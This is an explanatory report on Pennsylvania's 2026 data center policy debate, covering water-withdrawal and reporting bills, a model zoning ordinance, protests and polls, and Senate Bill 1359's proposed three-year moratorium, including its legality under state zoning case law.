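The bill would let DEP regulate how much water data centers take. The department already approves withdrawals by public water suppliers, but Pennsylvania, like most eastern states, has no general authority to regulate withdrawals by private users. The bill analysis in the House Environmental and Natural Resource Protection Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) identifies this gap.

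It covers sites with a proposed "consumptive use" of more than 100,000 gallons a day over 30 days. Consumptive use is water that a site does not return, usually because it evaporates. A data center that took 500,000 gallons a day from a river and put 420,000 back would consume 80,000 and fall below the threshold.

A developer whose project exceeds the threshold would have to notify DEP before applying for permits. The department would then ask for the water source, the expected daily, monthly and annual maximums, the temperature and quality of the water going in and out, and evidence that the withdrawal would not harm other users. DEP would have 30 days to reply in writing with any limits on the water available at the site.

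The bill would also add conditions to the permits that DEP issues under the state's Clean Streams Law. DEP would have to make sure that there was enough water for the project and that the project would not harm the supply or quality of water for neighbors, including those with private wells, or raise its cost. If DEP needed more evidence, it could require an aquifer test, in which engineers pump a well at a steady rate and measure how far the water level falls in nearby wells.

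DEP would have to refuse a request if it found "a reasonably foreseeable risk of adverse impact" to neighboring water users, streams, wetlands or other uses that its regulations specify. This standard is demanding because almost any large withdrawal lowers a stream or water table slightly. How strict it was in practice would depend largely on how the regulations defined an adverse impact. Developers could appeal to the state's Environmental Hearing Board.

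After the site opened, DEP would require monitoring of the water sources. If the data center was harming them, DEP would have to halt its withdrawals until the operator fixed the problem. A site that relied on evaporation for cooling might then have to shut down some of its servers. That risk would give an operator a stronger reason to be careful than any of the fines in House Bill 2150.

Webster nonetheless called it "a modest bill", according to the Altoona Mirror's *Data center water measure clears Pennsylvania House panel* (2026). The committee's senior Republican, Jack Rader, preferred local control and said the Delaware River Basin Commission already handles withdrawals. That is a fair point in his own Monroe County. The Delaware commission and its Susquehanna counterpart regulate large withdrawals in their basins, and the bill would still require developers there to get the relevant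 commission's approval. But the bill would change the most in the Ohio River basin, which includes Pittsburgh and most of western Pennsylvania, because neither commission covers it.

Riggleman (2026) argued in the chamber's memo, *Oppose H.B. 2246*, that the bill would move decisions from local governments to the state and expose sensitive plans before a developer knew whether a project was feasible. The confidentiality concern has some merit because House Bill 2246 lacks a clause like the one in House Bill 2150 that protects proprietary information. The state's public records law exempts trade secrets, but a developer might not want to rely on that alone.

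The objection about singling out data centers is also stronger for water than it was for electricity, because a neighbor's well falls by the same amount whether a data center or a bottling plant pumps the water. A Virginia bill in Caltech's collection would let regulators collect withdrawal data from any user averaging more than 10,000 gallons a day, except farms, which have their own threshold. Pennsylvania could have written Webster's bill the same way, but many more industries would then have opposed it.

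### Why the two water rules work better together

Suppose a data center opens in January 2028 and starts to lower the water level in nearby wells. Under House Bill 2150, its first annual report would be due a year and a half later, on July 1, 2029. The report might help explain the drop, but the company would already have paid for the building and its cooling system. Under House Bill 2246, DEP would have asked about the wells before construction, when the developer could still change the design or choose another site.

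Advance review has a weakness too, because it depends on estimates. Many developers in Pennsylvania have no identified tenant, though the tenant may decide which chips to install and how to cool them. A developer also has an incentive to estimate low, especially if the true figure is just above 100,000 gallons. DEP could use annual reports to see which estimates had been wrong.

Utah's law requires operators of large new data centers to report their expected water withdrawals at least 90 days before construction and their actual withdrawals every year afterwards. The threshold is 75 acre-feet a year, or about 67,000 gallons a day, and includes water that a site withdraws and later returns.

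### Do data centers use 300,000 to 5 million gallons a day?

PhillyVoice's *As data centers spread in Pa., lawmakers are proposing guardrails* (2026) puts data centers' water use at 300,000 to 5 million gallons a day. Huangpu gives the same range, with the lower figure for mid-sized sites and the higher for large ones. Neither article names a source. Webster said in PA Environment Daily's *PA House Passes Bill To Require A.I. Data Centers To Report Water* (2026) that larger sites use millions of gallons a day, but PublicSource wrote that some data centers can use millions of gallons a year, depending on how they are cooled.

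The range can be tested with simple physics. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that got rid of all the heat from its electricity this way would need about 9,500 gallons a day for each megawatt it used. At that rate, 300,000 gallons a day would cool a site drawing about 32 MW, and 5 million would cool one drawing about 525 MW. A 100 MW site running at 80% of peak would evaporate about 760,000 gallons a day. It would withdraw more, because cooling towers have to flush out some water to keep minerals from building up.

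So the range is plausible for data centers that rely on evaporation. It could be too low for the biggest campuses planned in Pennsylvania, since a 1,000 MW site cooled this way would evaporate more than 7 million gallons a day at 80% of peak. Average daily use over a full year would usually be lower because cold winter air can do some of the cooling.

But the range is a poor guide to water use at a site that cools by another method. Some data centers circulate the same water through sealed pipes and cool it with fans, much as a car radiator does. After the first fill they need little more water, even at several hundred megawatts. The term "closed loop" doesn't guarantee low water use, because the sealed pipes may pass their heat to a cooling tower that evaporates water. Residents should ask a developer how the heat finally leaves the site and how much water that takes on the hottest day.

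Differences in cooling probably also explain why comparisons of water use at data centers and golf courses vary. Diorio told WESA, the Pittsburgh public radio station, that some data centers use less water than a country club. WPSU, which carried the story, also mentioned an older study in which medium-sized data centers without advanced cooling used up to 18 times as much water as golf courses.

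The cooling method also determines which sites House Bill 2246 would cover. A data center that relied entirely on evaporation would reach 100,000 gallons a day at about 11 MW, while a 500 MW site cooled by fans might never reach it. The bill would thus encourage developers to save water, as intended, but fans and chillers generally use more electricity than evaporation, especially on hot afternoons, when the grid is under the greatest strain. Power plants may also use water to generate that extra electricity, offsetting some of the savings. House Bill 2150 would count only water used on site, while a California bill in Caltech's collection would also count the water used to generate a data center's electricity.

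### A model ordinance that no town has to adopt

House Bill 2151 passed 124-77 on April 13. Its sponsor, Democratic Representative Kyle Donahue, also represents part of Lackawanna County. The bill would create a model zoning ordinance that a municipality could adopt in full, in part or not at all. This would be most useful to towns whose rules do not mention data centers. Davanzo said many communities in his district had no zoning ordinance.

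The model would have to cover a data center's height and size, its distance from homes, noise and vibration, landscaping and screening, and emergency plans. Developers would have to study whether the local water supply was adequate and document that they had enough electrical capacity. Gundlach notes in *PA's Proposed Zoning Framework Could Reshape the Data Center Approval Landscape* that a late amendment added community benefits agreements, contracts in which a developer promises a town something in return for hosting the project. These would have to promote local hiring, including apprenticeships and skilled construction work. The drafters would consult environmental groups, municipal associations and state agencies, and update the model every year.

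Donahue originally gave the drafting to an office in the Department of Community and Economic Development, with a six-month deadline, according to BillTrack50's *PA HB2151* (2026). The department's job includes bringing businesses to Pennsylvania, and Donahue's constituents objected. He told PhillyVoice that he moved the work to avoid any appearance of industry pressure. The version that passed assigns it to the Local Government Commission, an agency of ten legislators from both parties and both chambers. PennFuture supported the bill but had worried about the department's record of helping the fossil fuel industry. Regan writes that PennFuture asked for public participation in the drafting.

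In *A Slippery Slope*, Physicians for Social Responsibility Pennsylvania criticizes the change because the commission's members are politicians who have no particular expertise in land use and may not represent the towns affected. The group is more concerned that developers would use the model against towns with stricter rules. A township that required a 1,000-foot setback might have to justify it to a judge when the state's model called for only 300. Even if the township would probably win, it might weaken its rules to avoid the cost of a lawsuit.

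Ginny Marcille-Kerslake of Food & Water Watch, which wanted a moratorium instead, made the same argument in PA Environment Daily's *PA House Passes Bills To Develop Model Zoning Ordinance* (2026). Food & Water Watch's *PA House Passes Model Ordinance to Speed Data Center Development* (2026) called the bill a threat to the zoning process that dozens of communities had used to stop data centers. Republican Representative Jamie Walsh, who was fighting several proposals in his Luzerne County district, also thought the bill would speed up construction.

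Donahue responded that the bill "does not override or diminish local control in any way", according to KYW Newsradio's *Pennsylvania House passes bills aimed at regulating data center development*. The bill's requirements would not reduce local control, but a developer's lawyer could still cite the model in court. Gundlach, who writes for a law firm and addresses developers, thinks the model could become a standard in practice even in towns that have not adopted it.

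This could help or hurt towns. A township that copied the state's noise limit would have a good defense if a developer called the limit unreasonable. Whether the bill protected towns overall would depend on how strict the model was, and the House voted before anyone had written it. Speaking for the chamber, Brinton asked for data center operators to have a role in the drafting and warned against limits on cooling technology or backup generators.

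Even an imperfect model ordinance would help a small borough with no rules and no planning staff. Ron Grutza of the Pennsylvania State Association of Boroughs called the bill a "critical resource" in PA House's *House Energy Committee advances bill to address energy affordability*. But PennFuture and other groups had already published free model ordinances, so towns that wanted stricter rules did not have to wait for the state. Regan acknowledges that an official version would reach many more local officials than an advocacy group can.

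## The April 22, 2026 march and the case for a three-year halt

The people who marched on the capitol on April 22 wanted Pennsylvania to approve no data centers for three years, while the sponsors of the House bills assumed that approvals would continue.

Food & Water Watch had been making a similar national demand since October 23, 2025, when it called for a halt to the approval and construction of large new data centers. In *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* (2025), it described itself as probably the first national organization to do so. More than 230 groups had joined the call by December, according to Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). By early April, more than 250 had joined, including 17 from Pennsylvania.

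### Fights over single sites

Many Pennsylvanians were already fighting individual projects. Hurdle (2025) reported for Inside Climate News that a developer dropped its plans in Blakely, a borough northeast of Scranton, in September 2025 after protests. Another developer withdrew a plan for 2 million square feet near Conshohocken, outside Philadelphia, that year over legal issues, according to MONTCO.Today's *What Southeastern PA Really Thinks of Data Centers* (2025). Opposition continued in August 2026, when residents booed and shouted at a hearing on a proposal in Plymouth Township, also near Conshohocken, according to WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*.

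By April 2026, petitions against the Conshohocken proposal and another in Limerick Township had a couple of thousand signatures, PhillyVoice reported. A petition against a data center at Pennhurst, a former state institution in Chester County, had more than 22,000. The surrounding township, East Vincent, has about 7,000 residents, so most of the signatures came from elsewhere.

Steve Hacker of East Vincent went 39 days without running water after his well dried up in October 2024, and showered at work or at the YMCA. Huangpu (2026), in *Many Pa. residents don't want data centers in their communities*, reports that Hacker blamed a drought but worried about how a data center would affect the next one.

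In Montour County, residents organized against a rezoning for a data center connected with Amazon. Colby Wesner, one of the organizers, filed many public records requests about the proposal (Downard, 2026, *Group Calling For Data Center Moratorium Rallies In PA Capitol*). Bucks County Beacon reported that the group won. Wesner later called the House's model zoning ordinance "a data center developer's dream".

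When opponents defeat a data center in one town, the developer can still try the next, and some towns do not think they can refuse. In December 2025 the council in Springdale, near Pittsburgh, reluctantly approved a 565,000-square-foot data center on the site of the former Cheswick coal plant. Axios reported that the plan met the zoning rules and that a denial could have led to a lawsuit. One critic told The Keystone that officials in small communities feel "boxed in by the fear of lawsuits". A statewide halt would take both the decision and the legal risk away from the council.

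Food & Water Watch therefore had little interest in pauses that each town would have to adopt for itself. On April 7, Representative Paul Friel, a Democrat, announced a bill to let municipalities halt data center development for 180 days. In Food & Water Watch's *PA Reps Float Weak Data Center Bill* (2026), organizer Ginny Marcille-Kerslake called the bill a "half-baked optional pause". She backed a three-year statewide moratorium that State Senator Katie Muth, also a Democrat, had announced in February. Muth introduced it in May as Senate Bill 1359.

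### PennFuture's conditions

PennFuture came to support a moratorium after working on the House bills. It had testified to both chambers and drafted amendments, but it doubted that a divided government would act in time. On March 18, 2026, PennFuture (2026) called for a halt to data center development until the legislature adopted policies that would:

- protect natural resources and the right to clean air and pure water in the state constitution
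- keep existing utility customers from subsidizing data centers
- make data centers show that they have secured enough power before they connect to the grid
- promote new clean energy that makes the grid more reliable and lowers bills

PennFuture was most worried about "hyperscale" sites, meaning very large ones. It counted more than 20 such proposals but gave no threshold in megawatts.

PennFuture kept pushing for the House bills. On May 4, it and Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania held a lobby day for a legislative package that included House Bill 1834, according to PA Environment Daily (2026). The two campaigns were compatible because the moratorium PennFuture wanted would end once good rules passed.

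If the halt had conditions instead of a fixed end date, developers could not build until the rules passed, so they would have a strong reason to help pass them, while people who never wanted data centers would have an equally strong reason to block the rules and keep the halt going. Someone would also have to decide when the state's protections had become "meaningful", PennFuture's word for the first condition. A three-year term avoids that dispute, but developers could wait it out, and the legislature could let it expire without writing any rules.

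### The march

The march fell on Earth Day, a Wednesday. According to Smith in *Pennsylvania groups rally in Harrisburg against data centers and deportation*, published the day before, about 150 people from around 15 groups planned to take part. The groups included Pennsylvania Stands Up, a progressive organization, and Make the Road PA, which works with immigrants.

Mary Collier of Pennsylvania Stands Up told Smith that the groups would meet lawmakers and press for policies to protect residents, affordability and natural resources. The groups also planned to release a report on large technology companies' growing presence in the state and to promote Muth's upcoming bill. Columbia Scanner's short notice, *Rally at Pa. Capitol calls for data center moratorium*, listed utility costs and environmental impact as the marchers' concerns but did not mention deportation.

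Reporters wrote all the known coverage before the march began, so it contains no attendance count or account of how lawmakers responded that day. It also names only a few of the 15 groups.

Even if all 150 came, it was a small demonstration for a state of 13 million people. Opposition was growing much faster online. Karen Feridun, a longtime environmental activist, started a Facebook group called Pennsylvania Data Center Resistance in January. The group passed 500 members two months later and had more than 41,000 by August (Young, 2026, *More data center proposals keep coming to Pennsylvania. So does the outcry*).

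Two House Democrats commented before the march. Kyle Mullins, who sponsored the reporting bill, told PhillyVoice that most municipalities were "not prepared" for data centers. He asked developers for transparency but did not endorse a halt. Kyle Donahue, who sponsored the model ordinance, explained why he preferred regulation.

### Time to write the rules

Tammy Murphy, who manages public policy for Make the Road PA, mainly wanted time. She described the amount of local legislation on data centers as "mind-boggling" and said a moratorium would let Pennsylvanians study alternative energy and see how data centers turned out elsewhere. She told PhillyVoice that they might then decide against data centers or build them "more carefully". Food & Water Watch wanted local governments and state agencies to use the time to update their regulations. Physicians for Social Responsibility Pennsylvania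 made a similar case in June in *Pennsylvania Is Not For Sale*, where Verkitus wrote that the halt would force officials to do proper research.

Pennsylvania's planning code generally makes a town judge a development plan by the ordinance in force when the developer filed it. If a town adopts a noise limit in June, it may not be able to apply the limit to a plan filed in May. A halt would give towns time to adopt rules before developers file more plans. It would also have come early enough to affect most projects, since developers had applied for a state permit for only about 20 of the more than 100 proposals by August.

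In response, Donahue said he doubted that a blanket ban would survive in court, given Pennsylvania's rule against exclusionary zoning. He also recalled the campaign against fracking, the technique of fracturing shale to release natural gas. By his account, opponents had "just said no" about 20 years earlier. He told PhillyVoice that "in the end, we lost" because the state had neither banned fracking nor put sensible limits on the drillers.

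New York, by contrast, held off on large-scale fracking in 2008 while it studied the effects, and announced a ban six years later. So a halt can last long enough for a state to study the effects, but developers also have reason to suspect that a pause for study will become permanent.

Donahue's comparison works better as a point about votes in Harrisburg. The moratorium the marchers wanted would give the legislature more time to write rules, but it would first have to pass the Republican Senate, which had not voted on any of the House's milder bills. The Senate majority leader, Joe Pittman, told Spotlight PA that he wanted Pennsylvania to compete with neighboring states for responsible development.

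That is a serious problem for anyone who would give up the regulation bills to pursue a halt. It matters less for PennFuture, which asked for both, than for Food & Water Watch, which opposed Donahue's ordinance outright.

### What the state could not undo

Murphy asked, "Once it's built, how do you scale it back?" PennFuture made the same argument by pointing to the warehouses that had spread across Pennsylvania before the state was ready for them. Wenonah Hauter, executive director of Food & Water Watch, wanted a halt to examine the possible harm "before it's too late".

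They are right about location, because no later law is likely to move a data center once it stands 200 feet from someone's house. A gas plant built to power one can run for decades. The legislature can still change the rules on electricity and water for existing sites. House Bill 2150 would require reports from data centers already in operation, and House Bill 1834 would make large ones reduce their use of the grid in an emergency. But changes get harder after construction, because an owner who has spent billions of dollars on a building will fight a rule that requires a new cooling system, and a regulator may hesitate to impose it.

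Rob Bair, president of the Pennsylvania Building and Construction Trades Council, argued that a halt would have lasting effects too. He told Huangpu in July, in *Lawmakers up transparency for data centers, leave $2B tax exemption untouched*, that it could "make yourself feel good" in the short term but do damage later. A company that builds its campus in Ohio during a Pennsylvania moratorium will not move it when the moratorium ends.

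Most of that loss would be construction work, since Amazon promised only 1,250 permanent jobs for its $20 billion. The loss still matters, and a statewide halt would impose it even where a data center would do little lasting harm, such as Amazon's site in Falls Township, on the grounds of a former steel plant. The argument about permanence is much stronger against a campus beside homes or on farmland, and strict rules on location could block those projects without a statewide halt.

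### Whether the demand will last

Murphy also asked whether data centers were "a boom and bust cycle" that would leave empty buildings on land that towns could have put to better use. Shapiro's August order gives this worry some support by describing most of the state's proposals as speculative.

If demand collapses, though, developers will abandon many of those proposals on their own. The greater danger is a site that closes early or that a developer leaves half finished. Deposits and exit fees, like those in the PUC's model tariff and House Bill 1834, would protect other customers from paying for unused substations, but they would not deal with the empty building. A town could address that by requiring the developer to set aside money for demolition, which would be far less drastic than a moratorium.

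A three-year halt would show which developers had real tenants, but it would also delay the projects that already had tenants.

The building trades see strong demand now. Boilermakers Local 154 in southwestern Pennsylvania recruited no apprentices for four years as power plants closed, but by spring 2026 it was assembling a class of more than 200, according to the Associated Press' *Data center demand is making bedfellows of construction unions, tech industry* (2026). Either a halt or a bust would hurt those apprentices, so their union has as much reason as Murphy to ask how long the work will last.

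### Electricity and water

Food & Water Watch estimated in October that by 2028 the country's AI data centers each year could use 300 terawatt-hours of electricity, enough for more than 28 million households, and 720 billion gallons of water just for cooling.

The two figures are inconsistent. Evaporating a gallon of water removes 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing 300 terawatt-hours would take about 120 billion gallons. The water estimate is six times that. It may include water that sites take in and return, or water that power plants use, but in that case it does not measure what data centers consume for cooling.

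PennFuture's warning that the industry could take billions of gallons of water a year from Pennsylvania is easier to defend. One 1,000 MW campus that used evaporative cooling and ran at 80% of its peak could use up to 2.8 billion gallons a year.

A statewide halt would protect water better than it would protect electric bills. A data center that is never built cannot lower the stream or wells beside it, but a project that moved to Ohio would still raise capacity prices in Pennsylvania. A national moratorium would avoid this problem, but the marchers were asking for a state one.

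Bair told the Associated Press that towns should work out what they need and ask the company for it, whether that is a better design or a large payment to the schools, rather than give a "blunt 'no'". Some towns may do well this way. But a payment to the schools does not help a neighbor whose well runs dry, and a council has little to bargain with if it must approve any plan that meets its ordinance. Towns would get better offers if developers thought the state might stop their projects.

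### Objections to what the computers do

Immigration advocates at the march also raised concerns about Palantir, a software company that has worked with the federal government on surveillance. One of its products is an AI platform that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) carry out deportations. In March 2026, Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia introduced a ready-made data center design intended to speed up construction. Murphy accused companies like Palantir of creating a "gold rush" to make everyone feel they had to join in.

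In a letter seeking support for the national moratorium, Food & Water Watch raised a different objection to AI itself, citing an AI executive's prediction that the technology could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

Union leaders and technology companies answer that the United States is racing China for leadership in AI, and that national security depends on winning. This argument will not persuade anyone who objects to how the American government uses AI at home.

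A more practical difficulty is that ICE can run the same software from a data center in another state, so a Pennsylvania moratorium would hardly affect deportations. Three years of research on wells and power lines would not make Palantir's work more acceptable to its critics either. People can reasonably reject an industry in their town because they object to its customers, but they would have the same objection after three years, so it supports a permanent ban.

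### The building trades' position

Bair supports some regulation that would let construction continue. He told Huangpu that he supported House Bill 1834 and Shapiro's plan to tie the sales tax exemption to environmental standards.

The unions have a large stake in data center construction. Mark McManus, president of the national plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told the Associated Press that its members were working on more than 90% of the country's data center projects. The Associated General Contractors of America, a trade group, estimates that only about a third of data center construction is union work. Both figures could be right, because a project counts toward McManus's figure even if only a few union pipefitters work there alongside a mostly nonunion crew.

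McManus acknowledged the criticism that unions had allied themselves with some of the world's richest companies. He said data centers "would still be getting built" if his union refused the work. That is a good reason for one union not to refuse alone, but it does not apply to a moratorium set by law, which would bind nonunion contractors too.

Unions helped fight a proposed statewide moratorium in Maine, which was later vetoed. In Pennsylvania, union members have spoken in favor of data centers at packed local meetings, including in Spring City, next to the Pennhurst site. Unions also have influence with Democrats, who would have to provide most of the votes for a halt. Muth told the Associated Press that she struggled to win over fellow Democrats because her legislation competed with weaker bills that the unions supported. "The unions don't want to promote anything that would impede data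 center development," she said.

### A pause or a ban

The groups calling for a halt wanted different outcomes. PennFuture would accept data centers once its four conditions were met. Murphy said she was open to either outcome, although it would be hard to write a rule that addressed her objections to Palantir.

The Delaware Riverkeeper Network is closer to outright opposition, and it later promoted an October rally under the slogan "No Data Centers!" Like PennFuture, it relies on the environmental rights in the state constitution. PennFuture thinks the legislature can protect those rights by regulating data centers, but the Riverkeeper Network thinks nobody can protect them if the largest sites are allowed to spread.

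Food & Water Watch's position is less clear. In its national letter, the group asks for a moratorium only "until adequate regulations can be enacted", but Hauter has called the industry dangerous, and the group opposed both Donahue's ordinance and Friel's local pause. A legislator seeking its support would have had trouble telling which regulations it considered adequate.

Other environmental groups focused on the bills already before the legislature. After the July budget, Tom Schuster, director of the Sierra Club's Pennsylvania chapter, issued a statement calling for comprehensive data center legislation. Katie Blume of Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania told Huangpu she was frustrated that the legislature had not passed substantive regulations.

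### The spring polls

Campaigners could point to two polls from early 2026 as signs of public support. In one, Quinnipiac University pollsters interviewed 836 registered voters in Pennsylvania by telephone from February 19 to 23 and asked, "Would you support or oppose building an AI data center in your community?" According to *Would Josh Shapiro Make a Good President?* (2026), 68% were opposed, 20% were in favor and 12% gave no opinion, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points.

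| Group | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 68% | 20% |
| Democrats | 81% | 12% |
| Independents | 67% | 22% |
| Republicans | 53% | 28% |
| Women | 75% | 11% |
| Men | 61% | 29% |

Quinnipiac University (2026) polled on the subject again in July and found 74% opposed, up from its earlier poll. The increase is about as large as sampling error alone could produce, so it is only modest evidence that opinion changed.

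The second poll was part of Muhlenberg College's annual public health survey. The college interviewed 500 Pennsylvania adults by telephone between March 10 and 17 and weighted the answers by gender, age, race and education, Pennsylvania Capital-Star (2026) reported. Muhlenberg College's *2026 Pennsylvania Health Survey* (2026) found that about one in five called data centers a crisis for the state, another 43% called them a problem but not a crisis, and one in five thought they were not a problem. News reports often combine the first two groups and cite 64%. With a sample of 500, the margin of error is at least four points.

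Neither poll measured support for a statewide moratorium. People who oppose a data center nearby may still support one elsewhere in the state. Emerson College Polling found signs of this in November 2025, when 38% of Pennsylvanians supported data centers in the state and 35% opposed them. Asked about one in or near their own community, 34% were in favor and 42% against. Emerson's figure for local opposition is far below Quinnipiac's, perhaps partly because 24% of Emerson's respondents were neutral or had no opinion, twice the share with no opinion in Quinnipiac's poll.

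The Muhlenberg result is even less specific, because a person who calls data centers a problem might want a moratorium, House Bill 1834 or only less noise from cooling fans. In September the Ohio River Valley Institute published Young's *Most Pennsylvanians Want Data Center Development Paused, Strongly Regulated, or Discouraged Altogether* (2026). The majority in that title combines people who want a pause with people who would be satisfied with strong rules.

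## Senate Bill 1359 and whether a halt would be lawful

When the marchers reached the capitol in April, the bill they supported had no text. Senator Katie Muth had described it in a memo on February 12, and she filed it on May 29, according to Food & Water Watch's *PA Sen. Muth Introduces Comprehensive Bipartisan Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The Senate formally introduced it on June 4 as Senate Bill 1359 and sent it to the Local Government Committee. The bill, which is less than three pages long, would stop more than most news reports mentioned and require less of the state than Muth had promised in her memo.

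### What the bill would stop

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1359* (2026) sets two thresholds for a "hyperscale" data center, based on its highest monthly demand. The threshold is 20 MW where the local electric utility has a peak load of at least 2,500 MW, and 1 MW where the utility is smaller. A bank or university could reach 1 MW with a single building of servers. PPL's peak load is far above 2,500 MW, so the 20 MW threshold would apply in much of central and eastern Pennsylvania. Times News' *Bipartisan desire to tap brakes on data centers* gives only the 20 MW figure.

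The bill adds together the demand of all the buildings at one location, so a developer could not avoid the hyperscale classification by dividing a campus into 19 MW pieces. It also adds "all load" of companies under common ownership, without limiting this to one site. Read literally, the bill would classify a 2 MW data center as hyperscale if its owner's other facilities used 18 MW elsewhere. A judge might reject that reading, but a large company planning a small site could not count on that.

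The halt would apply to new hyperscale data centers, expansions of existing ones, and expansions that would push smaller sites over the threshold. It would also cover new power plants and transmission equipment "required to power" a hyperscale site. A gas plant beside a campus clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a high-voltage line that serves both a data center and 50,000 homes would qualify, and the bill does not specify who would decide.

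During the halt, no state agency or local government could accept or approve a data center application, "regardless of when the application was or is received". This would stop zoning approvals, building permits and DEP's air and stormwater permits, even for projects that had been under review for years.

That clause appears to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to "a data center", without the word "hyperscale", so on its own it would block a site of any size. The title and the rest of the bill concern larger sites, and a court would probably limit the clause to those. Still, a township official would have good reason to refuse an application for a 3 MW site, because the bill voids any approval that violates it. The attorney general could also sue to enforce the halt.

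The bill does not revoke existing permits. The builders of the five proposals with every first-phase permit could argue that they were free to continue, since the ban on permits applies only to governments and the bill sets no fine for companies. But a large project needs more approvals as it proceeds, and the bill also bars approvals for the "commencement of operation". A developer might finish a building and then have to wait until the halt ends to start operating it.

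Senate Bill 1359 has no exemptions or hardship waivers, which could reduce support for it. Governor Janet Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium on April 24 because it made no exception for a $550 million redevelopment in Jay, according to *Data Center Legislation* (2026), a white paper by McGuireWoods, a law firm that advises developers.

### Three years with no required study

Under Senate Bill 1359, state agencies' only task during the halt would be to refuse applications. WVIA News' *A pause, more transparency and help for communities* (2026) reported that Muth promised in a February memo that agencies would have to study the effects of data centers and write clear rules based on health and safety. The printed bill requires no studies, sets no deadlines for new rules and provides no money for either.

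The halt would end after 36 months, whether or not anyone had written a rule. If it took effect on January 1, 2027, agencies could accept applications again on January 1, 2030. The legislature could shorten or extend the halt only by passing another law.

The bill also does not cancel applications that developers filed before the halt. The planning code generally applies the rules in force at filing, so a developer who filed a plan in 2026 could revive it in 2030 and argue that the old rules still apply, even if the township wrote better ones during the three-year halt.

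Another part of the planning code could lead to a lawsuit sooner. If a municipality does not decide on a development plan by the deadline, usually 90 days, the law treats the plan as approved. Senate Bill 1359 does not suspend that deadline. A developer could argue that its plan was approved because the township missed the deadline, and the state would reply that the moratorium made any such approval void. Adding a sentence to the bill to suspend the deadline would prevent the lawsuit.

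Muth did not expect the bill to pass as written. She told the Philadelphia magazine Grid, in *State Sen. Katie Muth discusses her push to pause Pennsylvania's data center*, that she had chosen three years knowing other legislators might shorten the pause. She thought an outright ban would be a "non-starter". She also called House Bill 1834 "more performative than impactful", but considered its protections for electricity customers acceptable.

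### The cosponsors and the June 23 rally

Two Republicans, Rosemary Brown of Monroe County and Elder Vogel of Beaver County, and one Democrat, Carolyn Comitta of Chester County, cosponsored the bill. The June 4 printing lists only Brown and Comitta, but Times News names both Republicans, and Muth told Grid that both had signed on without being asked.

Local proposals help explain their interest. Sen. Rosemary Brown's district includes Archbald, a borough near Scranton where developers have proposed six campuses with a total of 51 buildings, according to her office's *Senate Committee Votes on Brown's Statewide Data Center Moratorium Amendment*. Brown told WVIA News that after a year of research she still lacked consistent and accurate information about the industry. Muth lives in East Vincent Township, where a developer wants to build a data center and its power supply about 420 feet from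 a long-term care home for veterans.

On June 23, supporters of the bill rallied in the capitol rotunda. Food & Water Watch organized the event and arranged buses from western, northeastern and southeastern Pennsylvania, according to WPXI's *Western Pennsylvanians head to Harrisburg to support data center moratorium legislation* (2026). The group's press release, *180+ Impacted Residents Rally For Data Center Moratorium in Harrisburg, PA* (2026), gives the attendance as "180+" in its headline and "hundreds" in its first sentence. The group used "180+" again a week later, and that is the safer figure. It would make the rally slightly larger than the 150 people expected at the April march.

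The speakers mostly criticized Governor Shapiro. They objected to his role in Amazon's $20 billion investment, and Colby Wesner of Montour County called his voluntary standards for developers a "PR stunt". Sam Burleigh, also of Montour County, told Downard that some Democrats had written in Muth's name in the spring primary to protest against the governor. Brown and Republican Representative Jamie Walsh attended, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Residents call for Pa. data center moratorium*.

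Shapiro's spokesperson, Rosie Lapowsky, blamed Senate Republican leaders for refusing to act and urged the protesters to press them. She did not directly answer whether the governor would consider a statewide moratorium. Her advice was partly sound, since Senate Bill 1359 was in a committee with a Republican chair. But Muth also lacked votes among her fellow Democrats, and support from Shapiro, a Democrat, could have helped her win them.

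Stacy Garrity, Shapiro's Republican opponent, wanted a pause so that municipalities could update their zoning, but told Times News that a "full moratorium" was unnecessary.

### Why a township cannot exclude data centers

*Pennsylvania Doesn't Need a Data Center Moratorium*, an article by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that represents property owners, traces the rule that a municipality may not exclude a lawful use to *Exton Quarries* (1967). In that case the state supreme court struck down a ban on quarries in West Whiteland Township, Chester County. Three years later, in *Girsh*, the court ruled against a township whose zoning did not provide for apartments.

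A municipality can lose a zoning challenge even if it allows the use in a small area. In *Surrick* (1977), the court held that each municipality must accept its fair share of a region's growth. Judges ask whether the municipality is a logical place for growth, how much of its land is already developed, and whether its zoning leaves unreasonably little room for the use. In *Fernley* (1985), the court held that a municipality cannot defend a total ban by arguing that it lies outside the path of growth.

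The court developed the fair share test for housing, and it is unclear how well the test fits data centers. Planners can estimate how many homes a region needs, but a data center in Lackawanna County may serve customers anywhere in the world. The rule against total bans is a more immediate problem for townships. If a developer proves that an ordinance excludes data centers, a judge can order the township to allow the project, and the township may lose much of its say over the details.

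Kyle Donahue doubts that a blanket ban would survive in court. The cases support that doubt for a permanent ban by a township, but they are much less informative about a temporary halt by the legislature.

### *Naylor v. Township of Hellam*

A township cannot avoid the rule by calling its ban temporary. In July 1995, Hellam Township in York County stopped most new housing development for a year while it rewrote its plans, and later extended the moratorium by two months. Three landowners filed development plans in August 1996, about two weeks before the township's new rules took effect. The township rejected their plans, partly because of the moratorium, and the landowners sued.

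Two lower courts sided with the township. They reasoned that the power to plan must include the power to pause development, because otherwise developers would rush to file before new rules took effect. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed them, with one dissent, in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001). A municipality has only the powers that the legislature gives it, and the planning code gives it the power to write zoning rules. The court considered suspending development a separate power, which the code did not mention. Hellam had to review the plans under its old ordinance.

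The justices acknowledged that courts in other states, including Maine, Massachusetts and Minnesota, had upheld local moratoria without explicit permission from the legislature. They took the race to file seriously, but said that the legislature should deal with it. They quoted a 1949 decision that the legislature could authorize temporary halts "with proper safeguards". The legislature had not done so in the 52 years between the two cases.

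### Why the legislature has more power

*Naylor* therefore supports Muth's approach. The justices called the legislature's authority over municipal powers "supreme", so a statewide halt would not have the defect that invalidated Hellam's.

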